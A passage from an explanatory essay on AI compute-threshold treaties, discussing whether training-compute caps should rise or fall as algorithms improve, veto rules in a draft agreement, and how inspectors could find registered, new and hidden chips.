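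Some people want to raise the compute threshold even though better algorithms are already weakening it. The disagreement is about its purpose. A threshold meant to pick out the most advanced models has to rise as developers use more compute, while one meant to mark a fixed level of danger has to fall as algorithms get more out of each operation. American officials faced the same choice with their limits on chip exports. A threshold used as a filter can reasonably rise with the most advanced models if tests catch what it misses, but a cap that rose with them would not restrain anything.

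### The cost of lowering a ceiling

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the international body could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto, so either could block an adjustment that better algorithms had made necessary if it expected to gain from those algorithms.

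Even if both agreed, a lower ceiling would be harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into supervising known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain possible as the ceiling falls. Inspectors can always cut the power to a building they control, and very few companies can make advanced chips, so governments can track new ones from the factory.

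Hidden chips are much harder to find in smaller facilities, which look more like other buildings. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Even at half speed, 10,000 H100s could pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in less than three days, so the draft's ceiling is already far too low for satellites alone to enforce. Rahman concludes that developers could also evade the rules by spreading training across many small sites, so watching only for large ones is risky.

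Other records help but leave gaps. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It found the buildings that house only 15% of the total, but it was looking just for large sites and using public sources, so intelligence agencies could presumably locate more.

Scher and colleagues would require registration of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so a smaller unregistered group could not easily exceed it by itself. But if the ceiling had to fall to 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP after four years, the same chips could reach it in about nine days. Inspectors would then have to register much smaller groups, and eventually perhaps home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this would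 be feasible and consider it morally undesirable.

They would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient, and let supervised developers use only approved methods. They estimate that at most tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, and would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to detect violations. If these restrictions worked, the ceiling could stay where it was. But governments would have to restrain part of a scientific field as well as a measured quantity, and Carlsmith points out that research on algorithms is harder to track than chips.
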